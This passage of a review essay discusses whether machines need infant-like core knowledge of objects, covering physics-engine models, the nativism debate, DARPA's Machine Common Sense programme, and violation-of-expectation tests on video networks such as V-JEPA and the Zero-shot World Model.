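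The improved DQN eventually reached 83%, and another version 96%. The human figures are informal. Ullman and Tenenbaum each watched about two minutes of expert play on YouTube first, and the table gives each man's best single game, while the professional's score is an average over 30 sessions. Still, Ullman and Tenenbaum both scored more than 3,500 points after about five minutes of practice, so they clearly learned faster than the DQN.

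Its cause is harder to establish. A reviewer of the article pointed out that people and the DQN face different tasks, because a person brings years of experience to the game and the network starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed and said that this was their point. But comparing an experienced learner with an inexperienced one cannot show which part of the experience matters, or whether any of the person's advantage had to be innate.

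Later agents learned much faster without built-in physics. Researchers adopted about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games as a standard test. In 2021, Weirui Ye and colleagues' EfficientZero, a descendant of MuZero, averaged 194% of the human score across these games, with a median of 109%. On Frostbite, it scored only about 300 points, or 7% of the professional's average. In 2023, Max Schwarzer and colleagues' agent BBF averaged about 225% across the games and scored about 2,400 points on Frostbite, or 55% of the professional's average. Scoring rules vary a little between studies, but 55% is a large improvement on the 2016 figure of 3.5%. Better learning methods closed much of the gap that Lake and colleagues had used to argue for richer starting knowledge, though people still needed only minutes to learn the game.

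The article's other argument from Frostbite is about flexibility, so faster learning of a single fixed goal does not answer it. A competent player who is asked to get the lowest possible score, or to beat a friend by only a few points, can do so almost at once. The DQN would have to be retrained, because its Q values depend on the reward it was trained on. A model of how the floes and birds move stays correct when the goal changes, and a planner can use it with the new goal straight away.

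### A game engine in the head

The most specific proposal for start-up software is the physics-engine idea that Spelke favours, which she, Ullman, Peter Battaglia and Tenenbaum developed in *Mind Games*, a 2017 article. They suggest that, from what it sees, the mind reconstructs a set of objects with approximate positions, masses and friction, together with the forces acting on them. It then runs the scene forward a short way. Because it is unsure of the details, it does this several times from slightly different starting points, and the share of runs with a given outcome serves as its probability:

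p(fall | image) ≈ (number of runs in which the tower falls) / (total number of runs)

Suppose a brick sticks out over the edge of a table, and its centre appears to be 1 cm inside the edge. The brick will tip only if its centre is beyond the edge, so if the measurements were exact, it would stay put. But if the viewer's estimate of its position has a typical error of 2 cm, the centre will lie beyond the edge in about 31 of 100 runs, and the viewer will judge the chance of a fall to be about 31%.

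Now suppose an identical brick sits on top, with its centre apparently 2 cm beyond the edge. The pair tips if their joint centre of mass is beyond the edge, and it appears to be half a centimetre beyond. If the errors for the two bricks are independent, about 64 of 100 runs end in a fall. If the top brick is foam and weighs a tenth as much, the joint centre moves back inside the edge and only about 35 runs end in a fall. The numbers are only illustrative, but the idea is appealing because the same engine handles a new brick or a new material without further training.

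Simulations of this kind closely predict adults' judgements of whether a tower of blocks will fall. Tenenbaum, Saxe and Schulz (2022), in *Developing Intelligence Mission*, a set of talks at MIT, also describe an experiment in which infants saw coloured objects bounce around inside a container and briefly disappear from view before one came out. The less probable the outcome was according to the simulation, the longer the infants looked. The game-engine account could also explain why 10-month-olds who see a duck and a shoe in turn do not infer that there are two hidden objects. Games often use a rough body for each object to compute collisions and keep the detailed shape for display, and infants may likewise track rough bodies.

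A network can learn some of the same judgements without an explicit simulator. Researchers at Facebook trained one, called PhysNet, on between 100,000 and 200,000 scenes of small block towers. It matched people at predicting whether towers in real photographs would fall, and did better than them on synthetic images. But it learned only that one judgement, and only for towers of two to four cubes.

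The strongest criticism of the physics engine came from Davis and Marcus (2017), who also wanted machines to have rich models. In *Causal generative models are just a start*, they imagine someone carrying several small creatures in a closed steel box. Anyone can predict that the creatures will stay inside without knowing their shapes, how they move or where the box is going, but a simulator needs all of these details. They suggest that people reason instead from constraints, such as the fact that solid things cannot pass through steel. They also note that a physics engine would handle a gyroscope or a balance beam easily, whereas most people find gyroscopes baffling and often make mistakes about balance beams.

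Kenneth Forbus and Dedre Gentner similarly argued that intuitive physics consists largely of qualitative relationships, for instance that water boils sooner on a higher heat.

In their reply, the four authors connected such criticisms to an old dispute over whether people hold coherent theories or only fragments of them, and said they wanted to move beyond it. Their original article had already described the mental engine as approximate and incomplete, which helps answer the complaint that nobody computes exact trajectories. People could also simulate the steel box by guessing its missing details, and the creatures would stay inside on every run, although that seems a roundabout way to reach an obvious conclusion. The gyroscope is a harder case, because the theory has to explain why a general simulator works for falling blocks but not for gyroscopes. People may well use simulation for some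 problems and rules for others.

### Whether to build the ingredients in

In *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves* (Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), nineteen DeepMind researchers, including Battaglia, accept the list of ingredients but argue that agents should learn their own models with as little hand-engineering as possible. In their view, physics and psychology are unusual in having mature sciences that a designer can draw on, and nobody has a comparable theory of Japanese cuisine or ice skating. They also dispute that Bayesian Program Learning needed less prior experience than a neural network, since its designers drew on their own years of experience to decide what to build into it.

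Botvinick and colleagues favour building in general assumptions about structure rather than starting from a blank slate. One example is a network of Battaglia's that was designed to represent the world as objects and relations but learned the physics. It could make predictions for numbers of objects that were not in its training data. However, like the network with the ball and the barrier, it received input already divided into objects.

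James McClelland, who had helped to build that earlier network, wrote a more thorough objection with Hansen, Lampinen and colleagues, *Building on prior knowledge without building it in*. They agree that most networks of the time failed to use earlier experience, but they expect general learning to supply what is missing. Alphabets, for example, are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. A chess student predicts the opponent's moves, hears a teacher explain tactics and feels pleased at capturing a piece, so one game provides practice on many related tasks. A network that learned only from the final result would miss most of this. They also think that building in compositional representations would make a system less sensitive to context.

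In their reply, Lake and his co-authors treated the first of these disagreements as nature against nurture and the second as symbolic against sub-symbolic representations. They took neither side in either debate and looked for ways past both. They had already allowed that the start-up software might be learned, so they differed with DeepMind mainly about strategy. They had a real disagreement with Hansen and colleagues, because they had argued in the original article that training on many related tasks might not be enough unless the learner's representations were already compositional and causal.

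The later evidence favours the critics on some points. EfficientZero learned its own model of each game from pixels, as DeepMind's researchers had recommended. BBF did not plan with a model, which supports their warning against giving model-free methods only a minor role. Lake himself, with Marco Baroni, reported in *Nature* in 2023 that an ordinary neural network could learn to combine new words and instructions about as systematically as people do. They trained it on a long series of small tasks in which the meanings kept changing. They chose those tasks to encourage composition, but did not build symbolic rules into the network.

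Spelke also contributed a commentary, *Intelligent Machines and Human Minds* (2017), with the computer scientist Joseph Blass. They argued that deep learning systems trained on more data than any human could encounter cannot plausibly explain the first steps of learning in any animal. They expected the biggest advances from models that "begin with human core knowledge" and then learn as children do, and thought such models could also guide the construction of more intelligent machines. This is as close as Spelke comes to the engineering claim, but it is weaker than saying that intelligent machines must have core knowledge, because a system could be a poor model of a baby and still be very capable.

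### Testing machines on what infants know

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, took up the idea in its Machine Common Sense programme. Gunning's *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (2018) described two possible projects. One would learn common knowledge by reading the web. The other would learn from experience, as a child does, and develop models of objects, agents and places. Researchers would test this second system against milestones from the first 18 months of life, using violation of expectation among other methods. DARPA thus made core knowledge a target but left open whether a machine should start with it or acquire it.

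Tenenbaum's group received some of the funding. One of its systems, ADEPT, uses a neural network to identify the objects in a video and then follows them with a simple physics engine. While an object is behind a screen, ADEPT keeps several guesses about its position, and it registers surprise when what appears next does not fit them. Its judgements of impossible events were closer to people's than those of general-purpose networks were. Tenenbaum took this as some evidence for the approach, but noted that it did not show which parts of the model were right.

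Another system, EMPA, addressed the problem of Frostbite. It learns how the objects in an Atari-style game affect one another, and sets itself goals to learn more. Over roughly the first five minutes of play, it usually scored in the same range as people. However, Pedro Tsividis and his colleagues gave EMPA a description of the objects on the screen, whereas the DQN had to start from pixels. EMPA's speed therefore shows how useful it is to reason about objects and causes once the objects have been identified.

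The programme's most impressive figure comes from a DARPA competition for machines with infant-level common sense. According to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, a group led by Vikash Mansinghka succeeded on 98% of the tasks, which were based on infant development. Its model combined a neural network with Bayesian inverse planning, which infers an agent's likely goals from its actions. If an agent climbs a high wall to reach one toy but only a low wall to reach another, the model infers that the agent prefers the first toy. Both parts are designed for reasoning about minds, so the score probably reflects knowledge of agents more than of objects.

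The score shows that these concepts, once a machine has them, are enough to pass simple tests of the kind that infants pass. It does not show that a machine must start with them, because the designers supplied much of the structure without having to find out whether training could produce it. The score also does not measure how closely the machine resembles a baby. Infant studies usually report average looking times for a group, so there is no infant score of 98% or 60% to compare it with.

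Success on one set of tests does not guarantee success on another. In 2022, Tenenbaum said that no model could handle more than one of the infant benchmarks without retraining, whereas babies manage all of them. The models also ran only in simulated worlds, apart from some early work with robots. Tenenbaum later described the programme's results as very simple first steps.

### The authors' later work

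Tenenbaum still wants to build a machine that starts like a baby and learns like a child. In remarks that MIT published in November 2025, from a symposium the previous autumn, he proposed a new "computing stack" that combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning, probabilistic inference and interaction with the world. He objects that current AI can predict the shapes of proteins without knowing what a cell or a body is, whereas people build their knowledge up from simple things to complex ones.

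Tenenbaum's plan does include large language models. *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People* (Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024), on which he is a senior author, proposes AI partners that use these models alongside explicit models of the world and of the person they are helping. Tenenbaum and Gershman also co-wrote a 2025 paper, led by Lance Ying, that called for testing AI on newly invented games. The aim is to measure how efficiently a system can work out an unfamiliar world by exploring it, the same issue that Frostbite raised in 2016.

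Language models fit the original plan less well. Lake and colleagues had expected language to build on intuitive physics and psychology, and were unsure that more data and computing power alone would be enough. Language models became fluent by training on text, though no one had first given them an infant's understanding of objects. Ullman responded in 2023 by testing one on stories about what people believe. It often answered a standard story correctly but failed after a trivial change, such as making an opaque container transparent. That result applies to the models of the time, but the method remains useful for distinguishing general understanding from a familiar answer.

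Lake has gone furthest in investigating what learning can do by itself. Besides his work with Baroni, he and his colleagues have trained networks on video recorded from a single child's point of view, to find out how much can be learned from that experience with few built-in assumptions.

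## What trained neural networks show

To find out what a network has learned from a child's recordings, or from any other video, researchers need a test that doesn't rely on language. Most have borrowed violation of expectation from infant studies. They show the network two videos that match except for one physically impossible event, and have it predict what comes next in each. As with Munakata and colleagues' ball-and-barrier network, the "surprise" is just the prediction error, the distance between what the network predicted and what the video then showed. The score for a pair of videos is:

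S = E(impossible) − E(possible)

E is the average error over a video, and a pair counts as correct if S is positive. For example, a ball might roll behind a screen and then either come out on the other side, which is possible, or never reappear, which is impossible. Over four time steps, the errors might be 0.30, 0.32, 0.34 and 0.32 for the possible video, and 0.30, 0.32, 0.50 and 0.36 for the impossible one. The averages are 0.32 and 0.37, so S is 0.37 − 0.32 = 0.05 and the network gets the pair right. Only the sign of S affects the score, so a tiny positive difference counts as much as a large one. Guessing would get 50% of pairs right.

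### From given objects to raw video

Luis Piloto and three colleagues at DeepMind, including Battaglia and Botvinick, had an early success with this method in 2022. Their system, PLATO, received each video frame together with masks that marked which pixels belonged to which object. One part of the network compressed each object into a short code, and another predicted the next codes from the earlier ones. About 28 hours of simple computer-generated video were enough for PLATO to learn to tell possible from impossible events for five principles, including continuity and solidity.

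Piloto's team also trained versions that encoded the whole scene at once instead of object by object, and these did far worse on the same videos. The comparison is good evidence that object units made learning easier for networks of this kind. It doesn't show where a learner gets the units, because PLATO's designers supplied them.

V-JEPA, developed at Meta, receives no objects at all. It is a video version of the architecture that LeCun proposed in 2022. During training, the researchers hide large blocks of a video. An encoder f turns the visible part x into a representation, which is a list of numbers that describes it, and a predictor p estimates the representation of the hidden part y. Training reduces this error:

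error = | p(f(x)) − f̄(y) |

Here f̄ is a slowly updated copy of the encoder. Because the target is a representation rather than pixels, the network can leave out unpredictable details, such as the exact flicker of leaves. To measure surprise, researchers give the trained network the first frames of a test video and compute the same error for the frames that follow.

In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested V-JEPA on three sets of videos. It got 98% of video pairs right on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. A network that predicted pixels and two multimodal language models of the time did little better than untrained networks. The table gives results by principle for a smaller V-JEPA, averaged over five training runs, with the scores of untrained networks in brackets.

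| Principle | IntPhys | GRASP | InfLevel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | 85.7% (51.4%) | 70.7% (54.1%) | 72.1% (52.5%) |
| Continuity | 86.3% (51.2%) | 65.0% (55.0%) | – |
| Constant shape | 83.7% (51.7%) | – | – |
| Support | – | 98.1% (58.4%) | – |
| Gravity | – | 74.9% (55.3%) | No reliable gain |
| Inertia | – | 62.0% (54.3%) | – |
| Solidity | – | No reliable gain | No reliable gain |
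| Collision | – | No reliable gain | – |
| Constant colour | – | No reliable gain | – |

V-JEPA did best on tests of whether objects persist, keep their shape and have support. It learned little about solidity, which five-month-olds in the drawbridge experiment seemed to understand. Garrido and colleagues suggest that collisions may be too rare in the training videos, or that a learner may have to handle objects to understand how they interact. The network also processes only three or four seconds of video at a time.

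A version of the network trained on only 128 hours of online tutorials still scored above 70% on every principle in IntPhys. But the researchers kept total training equivalent to 30 years of video, so the network went through those 128 hours about 2,000 times, far more repetition than any infant gets. The kind of footage also mattered, since a version trained only on short clips of people moving and handling things scored close to chance.

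Garrido and colleagues conclude that an understanding of intuitive physics "does not require hardwired core knowledge". Their result is a strong argument against the claim that machines need innate content to learn object permanence and continuity. It shows that these principles can be learned, but not that babies learn them, so it does not count against Spelke's own thesis.

### Surprise in the wrong place

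A network can get a pair right for a reason unrelated to the impossible event. Xu and Cai (2026) checked for this in *Probing Where Surprise Happens* by marking where and when each violation becomes visible, then computing S for that region alone. They trained a V-JEPA on BabyView, a collection of recordings from cameras on young children's heads, and tested it on the videos made for PLATO.

In one pair, S was 0.069 at the violation but −0.017 over the whole video. The network had responded to the violation, but errors elsewhere in the video outweighed the response. In another pair, S was 0.0007 over the whole video but −0.032 at the violation, so the usual method counted a reaction to something irrelevant as a success. At an early stage of training, the two methods disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs, and accuracy was below 50% with both methods.

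The check lowers some scores and raises others. On continuity, the score of a V-JEPA trained on SAYCam, another collection of children's recordings, fell from about 80% to 54%, while that of a larger V-JEPA trained on internet video rose from about 68% to 73%. All four networks that Xu and Cai tested scored below 50% on inertia by either method. Adolph and Schmuckler made a similar complaint about total looking times in infant studies.

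Networks do worse on harder videos. IntPhys 2 has realistic scenes, changing shadows and, in some clips, a moving camera. People get about 96% right, while V-JEPA 2, a successor to V-JEPA trained on more than 1.7 million hours of video, gets 52%. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that classifiers trained on the internal activity of several video networks reached only 55% to 68%, so the problem was not just that the networks' outputs left out information they had encoded.

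### Learning from a child's recordings

Internet video differs from what a baby sees, and a network might learn more from video recorded from a child's point of view. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, tested this by training a V-JEPA model on SAYCam, which holds 472 hours of recordings from three children between 6 and 32 months old. The model scored 50% on IntPhys 2. The researchers suggest that networks may also need a record of the child's movements, to relate what the child sees to what the child does.

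The result is weaker than the title implies. V-JEPA 2 also scored close to chance, despite having thousands of times more data, so the test was too hard to show whether a child's view helps. The training was also short, since by Xu and Cai's reading of the released network, it processed about 260 hours of video, little more than half of one pass through the recordings. More training might not have been enough, though, because the network that went through 128 hours of tutorials about 2,000 times scored only 54%.

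Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, got much more from similar recordings by changing the learning machinery. Their Zero-shot World Model receives one complete frame, f₁, and a random 10% of the patches of a second frame, f₂, taken 150 to 450 milliseconds later. It has to fill in the rest:

predicted f₂ = Ψ(f₁, 10% of f₂)

Training adjusts the network Ψ to reduce the squared difference between the prediction and the real second frame. The first frame already shows what everything looks like, so the few patches from the second mainly show what has moved. This forces the network to separate appearance from motion.

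The researchers then get answers from the network without training it on any task. A short fixed program makes a small change to the input, runs the network with and without the change, and compares the two predictions. To find the outline of a cup, for example, the program shifts one small patch of the cup. If the network has learned that such things move as a whole, the rest of the cup will move in its prediction and the table will stay still. The program then groups the pixels that moved into one object. Other programs track motion, or estimate depth from two images taken side by side.

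The main version was trained on 868 hours of BabyView recordings from 34 children, or about three months of waking life. It was more than 90% accurate at judging which of two points was farther away. At dividing scenes into objects, it did about as well as several systems trained on human labels, but not as well as the best one. On a new test of brief physical events, such as a hand pushing one object into another or removing its support, it scored close to 100% in almost every category. A version trained on 132 hours from a single child did about as well on most tasks, even when it went through the recordings only once, in order of the child's age.

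The standard V-JEPA 2, trained on internet video, did well on the physical events, but a version trained on the same children's recordings fell short. The choice of model evidently matters more when the training data come from a child.

The physics test is fairly lenient. A prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the real outcome than the starting frame was, and the network is given the hand's final position. The test also omits object permanence, because a network that receives only two frames cannot retain information about an object that has gone out of view. The best evidence for learning from a child's experience therefore doesn't cover object permanence, the ability at the centre of the infant debate.

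The children's ages are another problem. The BabyView recordings start at about 5 months and the single child's at 9 months, but infants respond to impossible events involving hidden objects at three and a half months. The children wearing the cameras already knew a good deal about where to look. If a network learns something from this footage, it doesn't follow that a newborn could learn the same thing in its first few months.

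### Whether the readout programs are innate structure

Aw and colleagues call their position "architectural nativism". They treat the network's architecture, learning rule and readout programs as a small innate scaffold, and all the network's information about scenes as learned. In their view, the results challenge theories that infants have a large stock of innate concepts.

The performance depended on both the programs and the training. When the researchers replaced the programs with a generic method that matches similar features between images, the same trained network did only about as well as other self-supervised networks. The programs worked badly on a network trained with the masking spread evenly over both frames.

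The program for finding objects is nativist structure by Margolis and Laurence's standard, because it specialises in one subject. It is built on the assumption that the parts of one object move together, which is close to what four-month-olds relied on when they saw two moving rod ends as one rod. But the network had to learn which parts of a scene will move together, because the program contains no information about that. The program is much less than the innate representation of solid, lasting bodies that Spelke attributes to infants, though more than Sutton would build in. Aw and colleagues suggest that evolution could have supplied such programs, but leave open whether a child might learn them instead.

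### Chicks and networks in the same world

A few hundred hours of video are only a sample of what a child has seen. Newborn chicks allow a closer comparison, because experimenters can control everything a chick sees. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2023) used results from chicks that hatched in darkness and spent their first week seeing a single virtual object from a narrow range of angles. In the second week, the chicks recognised the object from 11 new ranges of angles.

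The researchers rebuilt the chicks' chamber in a video game engine and recorded 80,000 images from the viewpoint of a simulated chick moving through it. They trained vision transformers, general-purpose networks with less built-in spatial structure than convolutional ones, on these images. The training made the networks represent images more similarly if they were recorded within 300 milliseconds of each other, and less similarly otherwise. All but the smallest networks then recognised the object at least as well as the chicks did.

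The match between the networks and the chicks is not exact. To get an answer from a network, the researchers trained a simple classifier on labelled pictures of both test objects, whereas the chicks had no labels. In the main test, these pictures covered 11 of the 12 ranges of angles. The networks still matched the chicks when the classifier saw only one range, and did better than chance without any labels. The networks also went through their images 100 times, which amounts to more than two weeks of a chick's life, based on the researchers' rough estimate of how often an animal's visual system learns from a new image.

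The larger limitation is that recognising a shape from a new angle doesn't test Spelke's object system, which ignores shape when tracking hidden things. Object permanence is a better test of her theory. *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (Wood, Ullman and colleagues, 2024), which Spelke co-authored, describes chicks raised in a virtual world where an object that went behind one screen always came out from behind another. This group had only four chicks, but after thousands of these events and no normal ones, all four still looked for the object behind the screen where it had disappeared. So did four chicks raised in a normal world.

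A network that learns purely by prediction would probably learn the switch, because it was as regular as normal motion. This is a guess, since the experiment didn't include a network, but chicks probably differ in this way from the networks that match them on recognition. Wood and colleagues conclude that object permanence develops before hatching and resists contrary evidence. But experience still affects it, since chicks raised with objects that visibly jump from place to place develop it poorly.

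Like Tenenbaum at the MIT panel, the researchers suggest that retinal waves could prepare the brain for objects. They add that an early critical period could then fix the result in place. In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) tested the first part of this idea by training transformers on simulated retinal waves, with settings based on recordings from chicks. The early layers became sensitive to edges and the later ones to shape, and units in later layers responded to larger areas of the image. Newborn visual systems have all three features. The transformers developed none of these features when Pandey and colleagues scrambled the order of the images.

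Pandey and colleagues take this as evidence that genes need not be central to organising the visual system, and they list Spelke among those who believe genes are. But structure from retinal waves would count as innate by Spelke's definition, and genes would still have to help build the retina that produces the waves. The experiment also covered only edges and shapes. Nobody has yet shown that a network can learn from such waves that objects continue to exist when hidden.

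### Language and today's general models

Networks have also learned some words from children's recordings. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong, Lake and colleagues reported in *Science* that they had trained a network on 61 hours of video from one SAYCam child, together with about 37,500 utterances the child had heard. Given a common noun, the network then chose the right picture from four options about 62% of the time. Fluent language takes far more data. A child may hear around 100 million words by the age of 13, while Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), several hundred thousand times as much. Grammar alone seems to need much less. In 2023, the best entries in BabyLM, a competition that limits training to 100 million words, did about as well on grammar tests as a model trained on trillions.

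Current general models do well on many basic tasks but less reliably than people might expect. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people. The top five got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right on repeated tries and close variants. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. Only 16 of the questions concern everyday physics, including object permanence, so the exam tests visual perception more than core knowledge. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) traces 53% of failures on intuitive visual tasks to perception and only 5% to abstract reasoning. Models are particularly weak at counting, with accuracy between 4.6% and 27.5% in *HumanSightBench* (2026), but infants can't count exactly either. Models score higher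 than people on some spatial questions. In *FlowBench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 94% of questions about the relative positions of things in real scenes, compared with 87% for people, although the model and the people answered different subsets of the questions.

In *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child*, Luo, Li and Deng (2025) blamed models' failures on simple tasks on a lack of core knowledge. Their evidence came from models of GPT-4o's generation, which newer ones have long overtaken. They proposed teaching the missing principles with large amounts of synthetic data, without changing the architecture. In *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), including Luo and Deng, tried this on a video generator. Such systems can still produce objects that vanish behind a screen or pass through a wall. The team designed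 150 types of scene, some modelled on Baillargeon's infant experiments, and made 10,000 training examples of each. In blind comparisons by 20 people, the resulting model came third out of 14. The ranking doesn't measure how often the model's physics was right, but the approach gives designers a way to teach Spelke's principles through training examples instead of building them into the network.
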